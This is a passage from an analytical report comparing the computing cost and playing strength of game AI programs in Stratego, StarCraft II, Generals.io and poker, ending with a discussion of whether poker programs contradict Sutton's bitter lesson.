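Search added 123 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 67% against the version without it. A search using a fifth of the computation kept 60% of the gain. Without the penalty for deviating from the move network's policy, the program played far worse with search than without it, because the search exploited quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

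Most of Ataraxos's strength probably came from training. The team tested the move network alone against top players in Barrage, a variant with eight pieces a side, but not in full Stratego. Without search, a Barrage network trained in the same way beat three of the four top-ranked players, scoring 55% over 50 games against the highest-ranked, Pim Niemeijer. With search it scored 67% in a second series, although by then Niemeijer had practised against it for 50 games.

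### The match

Niemeijer has also won four world championships in full Stratego and spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Over three weeks in 2025, he played Ataraxos 20 times, winning one game, drawing four and losing 15. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and keep exploiting it.

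"Superhuman" seems a fair description of Ataraxos. It played Niemeijer only twenty times, and the games were not independent, since Niemeijer was learning from each one. But if the two had been equally strong, Ataraxos would have had only about a 1 in 3,900 chance of winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games. It also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

Ataraxos and DeepNash never played each other, so their strength can only be compared through their results against humans. DeepNash lost about a third of its demonstration games at the 2023 championship, and Niemeijer was one of the players who beat it. The players at the two events may have differed in strength, but the results all suggest that Ataraxos is the better program.

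### Where the 500-fold saving came from

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos | Approximate ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main training run | 1,024 TPUs for two to three months | 16 H100 GPUs for a week | – |
| Belief network | None | 4 H100 GPUs for four days | – |
| Cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 | 500 |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 160 million | 34 |
| Training examples | 5–10 trillion | 50 billion | 100–200 |

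DeepNash's cost is the least certain figure. Perolat and colleagues reported 1,024 TPU nodes, but the length of the run and the type of TPU are what the paper's corresponding author remembered when Sokota and colleagues asked. "Node" is also ambiguous. The estimate works out at about $2 per node-hour, a quarter of what Google charged for a four-chip device in AlphaStar's time, so it apparently counts each node as one chip. If each node was a four-chip device, DeepNash's computing and cost were both four times the estimate.

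A dollar bought much more computing in an H100 than in an older TPU. Comparing peak speeds removes this effect. At AlphaStar's figure of 420 teraFLOP/s for four chips, one chip reaches 105 teraFLOP/s. An H100 reaches about 990 in 16-bit arithmetic. For the main training runs:

- DeepNash: 1,024 × 105 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 5.3 to 7.9 × 10^6 s ≈ 5.7 to 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP
- Ataraxos: 16 × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 6.05 × 10^5 s ≈ 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP

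DeepNash therefore used about 60 to 90 times as much computation as Ataraxos, or 50 to 80 times as much including Ataraxos's belief network. These figures assume that both programs used a similar share of their chips' peak speed.

The saving of about 500 in cost then splits roughly into

7 (cheaper computing) × 34 (fewer games) × 2 (less computing per game)

The largest factor is better learning, since Ataraxos needed far fewer games to reach a higher level. This factor includes newer network designs and the design of the program's inputs, as well as the update rule. Although Ataraxos learned its strategy by itself, its input included hundreds of hand-designed maps of the board, recording such things as which pieces had threatened, fled from or protected others.

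The effect of the faster simulator is harder to isolate. The team wrote one that runs entirely on GPUs and aims for about 10 million board updates a second, which made the project possible on university hardware. In this calculation, its effect is included in the factor of two for computing per game, along with move selection, network size and how fully each team used its chips. The fast simulator explains little of the difference from DeepNash, though a slow one could have cancelled much of the gain from better learning.

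At 33% utilisation, DeepNash used about 1.9 to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as AlphaStar. Ataraxos, including its belief network, used about 3.6 × 10^21, near the upper bound for Libratus. Ataraxos was cheap for a program of its kind, but it still cost more than 50 times as much as Pluribus's blueprint.

### One game and two attempts

Comparing the two Stratego programs is cleaner than comparing poker with StarCraft, because both programs played the same game. The cost of an early attempt can be a poor guide to how much computing a game requires. Someone judging Stratego by DeepNash in 2022 would have concluded that even millions of dollars were not enough for superhuman play.

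The comparison between Ataraxos and DeepNash is weaker evidence about which idea made the difference. Nobody has trained R-NaD on Ataraxos's budget with the same networks and inputs, and DeepNash might have played almost as well after a much shorter run. The comparison also attracts attention because Ataraxos was so much cheaper, and a later program that cost more and did no better might never have been published.

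Results in other games make it less likely that Stratego is a special case. In two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the same approach set a record with about a hundredth of the computing power that the previous best program used. But the same team produced those results, and four of its six members had worked on the comparison of 7,000 runs. Independent groups have yet to show savings this large with the method.

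The $8,000 also excludes the research that made Ataraxos possible. Rudolph and colleagues list MMD among several methods inspired by Perolat and colleagues' earlier work on regularisation. DeepNash also came out of that work, so part of Ataraxos's method comes from the same research as the more expensive program.

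## Cheaper programs for real-time strategy and team battle games

Ataraxos cut the cost of top-level Stratego play about 500-fold in three years. No comparable reduction is known for StarCraft II or Dota 2. The closest example in Dota 2 is Rerun, OpenAI's second training run of OpenAI Five, which used about a fifth of the computing power under the same game restrictions. Tencent's program for Honor of Kings, a mobile game in the same genre, beat professionals and could play 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17. But Honor of Kings matches are much shorter, so the program can't be used to estimate what a similar one for Dota 2 would cost.

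StarCraft II has had more attempts. Tencent's TStarBot-X and StarCraft Commander, from the Chinese company inspir.ai, both appeared in 2020. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander. SenseTime (2022), another Chinese company, announced DI-star. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second Tencent program, ROA-Star. The table also includes a program for a much simpler strategy game, from *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026). V100 and H200 are Nvidia GPUs from 2017 and 2024, and a dash means the developers gave no figure.

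| Program | Hardware | Training time | Human games | Restrictions | Strongest human opposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar | 3,072 TPU cores, about 50,000 processor cores | 44 days | 971,000 | All three races, four maps | Grandmaster rating on the public server |
| TStarBot-X | 144 V100s, 13,440 processor cores | 57 days | 309,571 | Zerg against Zerg, one map | Two Grandmasters, 11–1 |
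| SCC | – | 58 days | 105,034 | Terran against Terran, one map | Two professionals, 4–0 |
| DI-star | – | Five weeks | Yes, number not given | Zerg against Zerg (released version) | "Parity" with professionals, no scores |
| ROA-Star | 256 V100s, 18,400 processor cores | 50 days | 120,938 | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Four professionals, 35–30 |
| Generals.io agent | Four H200s | Seven days | None | Full two-player game | The two highest-rated players, 189–67 and 32–18 |

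ROA-Star faced the hardest test of the StarCraft programs. Three professionals played it 20 times each and could study the replays between games. Two of them chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss. ROA-Star led all three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played, and it finished 32–28 overall. It also played two best-of-three matches against herO, then the second-ranked Protoss player in the world, winning one 2–0 and losing the other 2–1. These results show that ROA-Star played at a professional level, but they don't support the paper's description of it as superhuman.

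SCC's 4–0 record is weaker evidence. A player evenly matched with its opponents would win all four games about one time in 16, and four games gave the professionals little chance to find a weakness. Huang and colleagues also object that SCC acted much faster than people can. SCC averaged around 400 actions a minute by the end of training, compared with under 240 for ROA-Star. Wang and colleagues consider SCC's rate comparable to that of top players.

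### How much of the saving came from playing one race

AlphaStar's estimated $3.9 million paid for agents of all three races, so a fairer benchmark for a single-race program is $1.3 million. The prices used earlier for OpenAI Five's GPUs ($1 an hour) and Pluribus's processors (1.16 cents per core-hour) give:

- TStarBot-X: 197,000 GPU-hours and 18.4 million core-hours ≈ $410,000
- ROA-Star: 307,000 GPU-hours and 22.1 million core-hours ≈ $560,000

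TStarBot-X therefore cost about a third as much as AlphaStar per race, and ROA-Star a little under half. This comparison still favors the later programs, because each AlphaStar agent also had to learn to play against the other two races. At a GPU price of $2.50 an hour, ROA-Star would have cost about $1 million, and most of its saving would disappear.

ROA-Star's league trained on about 13 times fewer steps than AlphaStar's, so Huang and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that it used "orders of magnitude" fewer resources. Their main agent trained on 4.4 × 10^10 steps over the whole run, about a quarter as many as each of AlphaStar's agents. The league had four learning agents instead of 12 because it left out two races.

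SCC cut the amount of play much further. Its longest-trained agent ran at about 800 steps a second for 58 days, processing roughly 4 × 10^9 steps, a 47th of AlphaStar's figure. Wang and colleagues don't report how many GPUs this took, so the saving in dollars is unknown. The published evidence doesn't show that DI-star was cheaper. SenseTime gave no hardware figures, and DI-star played 100 million games, about four times as many as TStarBot-X needed.

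### Scaling AlphaStar's method down

The TStarBot-X team began with a close copy of AlphaStar's league. Its hardware processed training data at 1/30 of AlphaStar's speed and produced new data at 1/73. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days and stopped exploring. *TStarBot-X* concludes that a faithful copy cannot succeed with so little computing power.

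That claim may be too strong, because the copy differed from AlphaStar in other ways. The team's network had 20 million parameters instead of 139 million, and its imitation agent was weaker than AlphaStar's, so an exploiter that reset to human-like play struggled to catch up again. The system also used each piece of data about five times, and reusing data had slowed OpenAI Five's learning.

To make up for limited computing power, the team added more human knowledge. Some exploiters started from networks that had learned particular human strategies, such as an early attack with workers. The team also wrote six rules for how the main agent should respond to what it saw, such as preparing anti-aircraft units after spotting enemy aircraft. In the last 15 days, the team also penalised each agent for differing too much from its version of about 12 hours earlier. In week-long tests on the full hardware,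 this penalty clearly improved performance, while the rules helped only slightly.

Wang and colleagues found another way to reduce the training that exploiters needed. An exploiter could start from the current main agent, so it didn't have to relearn the game, and earn extra reward for following a chosen human strategy. SCC also needed surprisingly few human games. Imitation networks trained on 4,638 and 105,034 replays reached almost the same peak win rate against the built-in "elite" opponent, a little over 70%. Larger batches and better players' games later raised the win rate to 97%, about the same as AlphaStar's imitation agent had achieved with nine times as many replays.

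ROA-Star offers the best evidence that the learning itself improved, because Huang and colleagues also trained a copy of AlphaStar on the same hardware. Their changes were:

- Most exploiters trained on a specific human strategy, chosen either because it was working well for the main agent or because the main agent was executing it badly.
- A separate network predicted the opponent's hidden buildings and units, and agents earned a reward for scouting that improved its predictions.

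After ten days, the two main agents played every agent from both leagues. The copy of AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star won 84% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent. With the same amount of computing, better-directed exploiters and scouting made the program far harder to exploit, at least by the opponents in these leagues.

This comparison also casts doubt on one piece of evidence for AlphaStar's league, the declining success of its main exploiters. Huang and colleagues saw the same decline in their copy and concluded that the exploiters had become too weak to find the main agent's flaws. In AlphaStar's published games, some Grandmasters beat it easily with a Cannon Rush, an early attack that builds gun turrets beside the enemy base.

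All these programs still learned from human games. Programs trained on much smaller budgets have reached only much lower levels of play. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a single machine by letting it choose among ready-made sequences of actions, and it could beat the game's built-in opponents.

### Generals.io without a league or human games

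Straka and colleagues, two of whom had worked on DeepStack, dropped the league, the human games and the shaped rewards. Their game, Generals.io, takes place on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Every half-second, each player can move one army to a neighbouring cell, sending either half of its units or all but one. Opposing units cancel out one for one, and a player wins by capturing the enemy's base, called the general. Land and captured castles produce more units. Players see only their own cells and the cells around them, but a scoreboard shows each side's total land and units.

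The agent is a network of 15 million parameters that learned with PPO, always playing against its current self. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus a shrinking bonus for varied actions. These rewards alone would not have been enough at first, because a player that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general. The team therefore started training with the generals 2–6 steps apart. The distance increased each time the agent won at least 60% of 512 games against a random opponent, and after four increases it reached the 17–28 steps of the real game. This curriculum partly replaced the human games that AlphaStar learned from and the shaped rewards that OpenAI Five used.

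The final run took 672 GPU-hours, a quarter of what Ataraxos's main run used. At Ataraxos's price per GPU-hour, it would cost about $1,750. The agent then played on the public site for two months in 2026, running on a laptop without a GPU. It was first in all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. Its record was 189–67 against Mithraaaa, whom the site's community regards as the best player ever, and 32–18 against shimatetsu, who shares the highest human rating.

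"Superhuman" is a fair description. Mithraaaa had 256 games to find a reliable way to win, far more than any professional had against AlphaStar's final version. The record against shimatetsu is less conclusive, since a player of equal strength would do that well by chance about 3% of the time. Neither record measures exploitability, and people still won about one game in five.

In tests of individual parts of the method, Straka and colleagues found that:

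- Playing with a running average of the network's parameters, covering roughly the last 1,000 training rounds, was worth 65 Elo points on average, though only 32 by the end.
- Training on only the moves with the largest estimated advantages, as Ataraxos did, was worth 150–250 Elo after 24 hours. The gain came from faster rounds. Ataraxos's team had also found better learning per game, but here any such gain was within the noise.
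- Shaped rewards gave a lead of about 150 Elo after 24 hours and 90 after 48 hours. In two of four pairs of runs, the lead had vanished by then.
- Three different schedules for reducing the learning rate and the bonus for varied actions gave similar results, although the team ran each only once.

The third result suggests that shaped rewards mainly reduced the computing needed. A comparison with an earlier Generals.io agent from two of the same researchers also suggests this. The earlier agent used human games, shaped rewards and a small population of opponents, and reached only the top 25 on the site. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against it and lost the other to a connection failure. A simpler method with much more play beat a more elaborate one, which seems to support OpenAI's argument for scale more than the case for cleverer algorithms. Straka and colleagues themselves add the condition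 "given enough compute".

They didn't train a league for comparison, so a league might have produced a stronger agent, or an equally strong one sooner. Their result shows only that a league wasn't necessary for this game.

### What a faster simulator saves

Straka and colleagues rewrote Generals.io to run entirely on a GPU. One H200 can simulate up to 42.8 million turns a second, compared with 8,800 for the previous simulator on a 64-thread server. They replayed 10,000 human games in the new version, and every cell matched the real game on every turn.

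The agent that played on the site had trained for 38,000 rounds, each with 262,144 turns of play on each of four GPUs:

38,000 × 4 × 262,144 ≈ 4.0 × 10^10 turns

The old simulator would have needed 52 days on that server, or about 80,000 thread-hours. In training, the new one handled only a few hundred games at once, which kept it below its top speed. Even at 2.5 million turns a second, it would need 4.4 GPU-hours, less than 1% of the run, so nearly all the remaining time went into the neural network.

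The rewrite saved less money than one would expect from the speeds. The old simulator's processor time would have cost about $930 at Pluribus's rate, so the rewrite cut the total cost by roughly a third. Convenience was the larger benefit, since the old simulator would have needed seven or eight servers to keep up with a one-week run.

For the same reason, a faster simulator could remove only part of the cost of programs for the larger games. Running StarCraft accounted for about 16% of AlphaStar's estimated cost and about half of TStarBot-X's, and running Dota accounted for about 30% of OpenAI Five's. AlphaStar would still have cost more than $3 million if the simulator had been free to run.

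### Why StarCraft II might still be expensive

Generals.io is a much simpler game than StarCraft II. A player has at most 4,761 options each turn (23 × 23 cells with nine choices each), compared with roughly 10^26 in StarCraft II. It has only one kind of unit, so an army can't be the wrong type for its opponent. This removes one source of the strategic cycles that AlphaStar's league was meant to handle.

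The curriculum might not carry over to StarCraft either. When two generals start a few steps apart, random moves will sometimes win. Even if StarCraft bases were moved closer together, an agent would still have to discover which buildings it needs, and in what order, before it could produce most kinds of unit. A small-scale version of AlphaStar trained without human games never got past the "very easy" opponent.

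Wang and colleagues used PPO in StarCraft and reported that ordinary self-play wasn't enough, so they built a league. They gave no figures for that comparison, and their work predates researchers' re-examination of how to tune PPO for games with hidden information. A well-tuned agent playing only itself might now do better. Someone would have to train one on the full game, with all three races, to find out whether AlphaStar's cost came mostly from StarCraft itself or from the methods of 2019.

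## Whether poker was cheap because of the game or the algorithms

AlphaStar's high cost might be due to StarCraft II itself or to the methods of 2019. Likewise, Pluribus's blueprint may have cost only $144 because hold'em is an easy game to compute, or because CFR and search are very efficient.

### What makes hold'em easy to compute

| | Texas hold'em | Stratego | StarCraft II | Dota 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
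| Decisions per game | Two or three per hand | Hundreds | About 2,400–4,000 | About 20,000 |
| Actions per decision | Up to 20,000, but programs consider only a few | Tens | About 10^26 | 8,000–80,000 |
| Hidden information | 1,326 possible hands | Over 10^33 arrangements | Everything out of sight (no usable count) | Everything out of sight (no usable count) |
| Computing to simulate one step | About 1 microsecond on one core | About 0.1 microseconds on one GPU | About 0.1 seconds on one core | About 0.1 seconds on one core |

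The number of StarCraft decisions is based on a ten-minute game at 240–400 actions a minute, the rates of ROA-Star and SCC. The processor times per step for the esports are rough estimates, equal to the number of processors running games divided by the number of steps they produce each second. The hold'em figure comes from the solution of the limit game and also includes the time spent updating regrets. A step in either esport therefore takes tens of thousands of times as much processor time as one in hold'em.

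CFR tries many alternatives at each decision, so each step must take little compute. It also needs exact rules, which poker has. Poker hands are short enough that Libratus could search from the third betting round to the end of the hand.

Public betting also helps. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) points out that both players see every bet, so a program's previous search can cover the opponent's next action. DeepStack and Libratus could take the opponent values they needed from that search. In a game with hidden moves, play may reach a position that the last search didn't cover.

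The small number of private hands each player can hold matters most, but mainly because Pluribus could track each player's hands separately. There are 1,326 × 1,225, or about 1.6 million, ways to deal private cards to two players, and about 1.5 × 10^18 ways to deal them to six. Pluribus never had to list these combinations, because it could keep a separate set of 1,326 probabilities for each player. This works because chance deals the hands and everyone sees the betting, so the hands are independent except that two players can't hold the same card. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) says that Pluribus would not have been feasible without shortcuts specific to poker.

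### How far costs fell while the game stayed the same

Hold'em had these features long before programs could play it well. In 1997 two leading researchers, Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. The best method then was linear programming, which needs memory proportional to the square of the number of information sets, while CFR needs memory proportional to the number itself.

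According to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), linear programming solved a simplified poker game with 3.9 million information sets in 2005, and by 2012 CFR had solved one with 38 billion. Limit hold'em has 13.8 trillion, even when equivalent situations, such as hands that differ only by swapping suits, are counted as one. Solving it with linear programming would have taken about 10^13 times as much memory as the 2005 game did.

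Even with CFR+, solving limit hold'em took a large cluster more than two months. The strategy and regrets would normally have taken 262 TB to store, but the team compressed them to under 11 TB and kept them on disk. Each of the 1,579 passes through the game took about 61 minutes. The computation used 900 core-years, which would cost about $90,000 at Pluribus's price per core-hour.

The resulting program, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, just under the 1 mbb/game threshold Bowling and colleagues chose for calling the game "essentially" solved. Someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would play about 61 million hands and still have at least a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind through bad luck.

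Beating people requires much less than near-perfect play. An earlier program, Polaris, narrowly beat professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, although an opponent that fully exploited its weaknesses could have won 235 mbb/game from it. Polaris lost only 22 mbb/game to Cepheus, which isn't designed to exploit its opponents' weaknesses. Pluribus needed little computing power partly because it only had to beat professionals, not play almost perfectly.

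The computing power used for two-player no-limit hold'em programs also varied enormously. The table compares programs by their margin against Slumbot, which won the 2018 computer poker competition. It includes Student of Games and AlphaHoldem, which Zhao, Yan and colleagues presented in *AlphaHoldem* (2022). The teams used different versions of Slumbot, so small differences in the margins mean little.

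| Program | Method | Computing before play | Margin against Slumbot (mbb/game) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slumbot | CFR without search | 250,000 core-hours | – |
| Baby Tartanian8 | CFR without search | 2 million core-hours | 36 |
| Modicum | CFR with search | 700 core-hours | 11 |
| ReBeL | Self-play with search | Up to 1,024 GPUs, duration unknown | 45 |
| Copy of DeepStack | Learned values with search | 120 GPUs for three weeks | 103 |
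| AlphaHoldem | Policy gradient without search | 580 GPU-hours and 4,000 core-hours | 112 |
| Student of Games | Self-play with search | Similar to an AlphaZero run with 3,500 TPUs | 7 |

Based on Brown and colleagues' figures, Modicum beat Slumbot using about 1/360 of Slumbot's core-hours, and it used an even smaller fraction of Baby Tartanian8's. All three programs played the same game, so better algorithms must explain most of the difference. But those algorithms also relied on features of hold'em, such as the short betting rounds that limited how much computation Modicum's search needed.

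### Learning to play hold'em without search

CFR and search were probably not the main reason poker was cheap, because AlphaHoldem learned as OpenAI Five did and was also cheap to train. Its training took three days on one server with eight GPUs, which would cost about $630 at the prices used earlier for OpenAI Five's GPUs and Pluribus's processors. It makes each decision in 2.9 milliseconds, without search.

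AlphaHoldem has 8.6 million parameters. One part of its network processes the cards as 4 × 13 grids, with a row for each suit, and another processes the betting history. It trains with PPO by playing against its best past versions.

Zhao and colleagues changed PPO in two ways to cope with the large swings in poker results. If a bad action has become ten times as likely, ordinary PPO multiplies its penalty by ten, while AlphaHoldem limits the factor to three. AlphaHoldem also caps the wins and losses it learns to predict at the number of chips each player has put into the pot.

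In shorter tests, each using a tenth of the full training data, the complete AlphaHoldem program reached an Elo rating of 1,597. It reached 1,257 with ordinary PPO and 1,033 with plain self-play. Training a population of agents, as AlphaStar did, gave 892, possibly because a population needs more data. Replacing the card and betting grids with simple lists of numbers gave 78. AlphaHoldem's low computing needs therefore depended heavily on a good way of presenting the game to the network.

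The evidence that AlphaHoldem plays at the highest level is weaker. It clearly beat Slumbot over 100,000 hands. It beat the copy of DeepStack by 17 mbb/game, but the 95% margin of error was 22, so the paper's claim of a statistically significant win is wrong. It won 10 mbb/game against four professionals over 10,000 hands, with a margin of error of 65, so it might have been better or worse than they were.

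A program can also do well in matches despite serious weaknesses. Slumbot won a major competition, but an earlier version lost 522 mbb/game to local best response, the program that looks for simple ways to exploit an opponent. In limit hold'em, the University of Alberta's 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its 2008 program did, even though the 2009 program was more exploitable (441 mbb/game, up from 267). Zhao and colleagues didn't report a test of this kind for AlphaHoldem.

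Later hold'em research has also used modest hardware. The experiments in *RL-CFR* (2024), which uses reinforcement learning to choose the bet sizes that CFR considers, ran on one server with eight GPUs and an 80-core processor. *AlphaExploitem* builds on AlphaHoldem partly because AlphaHoldem needed little computing power.

### Equilibrium search beyond poker

Student of Games applies one algorithm to chess, Go, hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose location is usually hidden. Its search alternates between running CFR on a small tree of future positions and adding promising new positions to the tree. A network trained through self-play estimates the values at the edge of the tree.

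The program played all four games well, but specialised programs were often much stronger. In chess, it rated 172 Elo points below AlphaZero when each ran 60,000 simulations per move. In Go, it won only two of 400 games against a version of AlphaZero. In Scotland Yard, it won 55% of games against the leading program, using 400 simulations per move to its opponent's 10 million. In hold'em, it beat Slumbot by only 7 mbb/game, although it considered only one bet size per hand. It won 434 mbb/game against local best response, so it had no obvious weakness.

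This generality took a lot of compute. Schmid and colleagues used 3,500 TPUs to generate games in their AlphaZero runs for chess and Go, and they say Student of Games used similar resources. They don't give a separate total for hold'em. A system that uses CFR with search can therefore still need a lot of compute, even when its games include poker.

Zhang and Sandholm's Fog of War chess program, Obscuro, took far less compute to run. In this game, players see only the squares their pieces can move to and win by capturing the king. Obscuro keeps a list of every position the opponent's pieces could be in, usually no more than a million, and samples a few hundred of them for each search. It discards positions that both players know the other has ruled out, then runs a version of CFR on the rest.

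Running on a desktop computer with six processor cores, Obscuro beat the top-ranked human 16–4. The player could study the first ten games overnight before playing the other ten. If the two had been equally strong, the chance of a result at least this one-sided in either direction would have been about 1.2%.

Obscuro needed no training of its own, but it evaluated positions with Stockfish 14, a leading chess program whose development cost isn't in the total. The full version scored 82% against a version that used a simple hand-written evaluation instead. That is a gap of about 260 Elo points, slightly more than Obscuro's lead over the top human. Search alone might therefore have produced a program that ran on a desktop computer and was about as good as the best player, but not clearly better.

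These results show that equilibrium search can work well outside poker, but neither program's method would transfer directly to Stratego or the esports. Student of Games has to list every hidden situation a player might be in, and Obscuro has to list every possible position, which is impossible with Stratego's 10^33 arrangements. The esports are also slow to simulate. Obscuro's search tree, built up over successive moves, contained about 1.07 million positions on average. Simulating that many steps in StarCraft II would take about 30 core-hours for a single decision.

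### How much each explanation carries

AlphaHoldem makes a rough split possible, because it used the same broad kind of learning as the esports programs. AlphaStar cost about 27,000 times as much as Pluribus's blueprint:

27,000 ≈ 4.4 (from Pluribus to AlphaHoldem) × 6,200 (from AlphaHoldem to AlphaStar)

On these figures, the game explains far more of the gap than the choice between CFR and policy gradients. AlphaHoldem may have been weaker than Pluribus, but even if matching Pluribus had taken ten times as much training, the game would still account for a factor of about 620.

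Rerun, OpenAI's second training run for Dota 2, learned from roughly 3 × 10^12 time steps, nearly 500 times as many decisions as AlphaHoldem even if the five heroes' actions count as one. Those steps came from only about 75 million games, compared with AlphaHoldem's 2.7 billion hands. Dota needed more computing despite the fewer games because each game was so long and each decision required a much larger network.

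The factor of 6,200 may still overstate the role of the game, because it includes any inefficiency in AlphaStar's methods. In Stratego, Ataraxos needed 60 to 90 times less computation for its main training run than DeepNash. A similar reduction in StarCraft II, which nobody has achieved, would cut the factor for the game to between 70 and 100, and algorithms would then explain more of the gap. On current evidence, hold'em's structure probably explains most of the gap between poker and the esports, while better algorithms probably explain most of the drop in computation within poker.

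Testing this properly would require training one method on both poker and an esport. Sokota and colleagues have come closest, applying the techniques behind Ataraxos to Stratego, its Barrage variant, Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, but none of these is hold'em or an esport. A full test would apply the same techniques to two-player no-limit hold'em and StarCraft II, count the cost of simulation as well as learning, and train both programs until they could beat professionals who had time to look for weaknesses. If StarCraft II still cost thousands of times as much, the game would be the main reason. If the ratio fell below a hundred, much of AlphaStar's cost would have come from its methods.

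## Whether poker programs contradict the bitter lesson

In March 2019, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a short essay arguing that AI researchers overrate their own knowledge and underrate computing power. Poker looks like a counterexample. Pluribus, which played professionals a few months later, needed about 1,200 times fewer core-hours than Libratus, and better algorithms explain much of the drop.

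### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019) claims in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" have proved the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers usually work as if the amount of computing were fixed, in which case expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computing becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.

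Sutton describes a pattern with four steps:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program.
2. The program improves in the short term, and the researchers find the work satisfying.
3. Progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hold it back.
4. A rival approach that scales up search and learning eventually makes the breakthrough.

Sutton accepts that building in human knowledge and using more computing don't have to conflict, but he argues that in practice they do. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, and they become attached to their approach. Built-in knowledge also complicates a program in ways that make extra computing less useful.

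Sutton's essay takes its examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and doesn't discuss poker. The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer chess researchers had been trying to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with search and self-play. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

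The phrase "brute force" appears in Sutton's essay only as a complaint by the defeated chess researchers. In notes replying to the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen nevertheless summarises the lesson as a victory for "brute force computation". That wording suggests that efficiency doesn't matter, which Sutton never claims.

### The case that poker is a counterexample

Sutton's explanation depends on computing getting cheaper, which can't explain a fall in core-hours. Faster processors could explain only a little of that fall over two and a half years. Modicum is a cleaner example than Pluribus because it cut the computing while still playing the two-player game.

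CFR also relies on human theory, since mathematicians, not programs, worked out Nash equilibrium and regret matching. Sutton specifically warns against building in "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". Nash equilibrium, on which CFR's whole design depends, is a simple way to think about multiple agents.

### The case that poker fits

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) has no poker strategy built in. Game theory defines what makes a strategy good, and the program computes one. CFR turns extra computing into better play in many games, and researchers have used versions of it in Goofspiel, Scotland Yard and Fog of War chess. Search also turns extra computing into better play, but does so during the game. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", but CFR isn't modeled on how poker professionals think.

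This defence works well for CFR but less well for Pluribus as a whole, because Sutton would expect the program's abstraction and poker-specific shortcuts to disappear.

Poker programs have largely followed the bitter lesson. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) traces the earliest ones, such as Loki in 1998, to hand-written betting rules. Programs with such rules ended up hundreds of mbb/game behind those that computed equilibria. Programs that relied on abstraction, such as Slumbot, the 2018 competition winner, were later beaten too. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 Slumbot lost by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands to GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that learned through self-play and computes its strategy as it plays. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues work for the company that sells GTO Wizard AI, but AlphaHoldem and a copy of DeepStack,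 which also rely on learned networks, each beat Slumbot by more than 100 mbb/game.

The learned replacements did not always need less computing. ReBeL needed far more than Modicum had used two years earlier with a hand-designed abstraction. For a team with a small budget, using poker knowledge was still the better choice in 2020. This is consistent with Sutton's second step, that built-in knowledge helps for a while.

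Noam Brown, who built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm and now works at OpenAI, presents poker as consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson. In *RL for LLMs*, slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) recalls that the annual poker competition "turned into a competition of scaling models". In 2015 Claudico, Carnegie Mellon's program, lost to four professionals by 91 mbb/game over 80,000 hands. Brown then discusses the gains from search in poker and Go, and language models that reason for longer before answering. The slides end by quoting Sutton on search and learning.

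Brown's employer sells such models, so he has an interest in this reading. His history also complicates it, because years of scaling up blueprints did not beat the professionals. Libratus won only after researchers had found a sound way to search with hidden information, and search then let them use additional computing much more effectively.

### Three different claims

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. The first is that whoever has the most computing power at a given time wins. This is false. Ataraxos, for example, used far less computation than DeepNash and achieved better results against people. Sutton doesn't make this claim, since he says in the second step of his argument that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term.

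In a September 2025 interview titled *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that, under the bitter lesson, hand-tuning can work but scales much worse than computation. Sutton agreed, so the essay's claim is that methods that scale win over the long run.

Poker supports this long-run claim. Over about two decades, equilibrium computation replaced hand-written rules, and learned networks replaced hand-made abstractions. Stratego also fits fairly well, since Ataraxos relied on self-play and search, although its designers still put some knowledge of the game into its inputs.

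StarCraft II is harder to reconcile with the bitter lesson. Sutton told Patel that researchers could always begin with human knowledge and then scale up, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". AlphaStar succeeded with this approach, and the strongest later StarCraft programs have also used human games. The Generals.io agent succeeded without them, but Generals.io is a far simpler game.

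A defender of the lesson could reply that StarCraft is still at the second step. That may be true, but the long-run claim is hard to test because it sets no deadline, so people can always say that a general method that is behind hasn't caught up yet. Stronger evidence against the claim would be a game in which programs built on human knowledge kept their lead while everyone's computing power grew a thousandfold. StarCraft hasn't provided that test, because nobody has published a training run without human games on anything like AlphaStar's scale.

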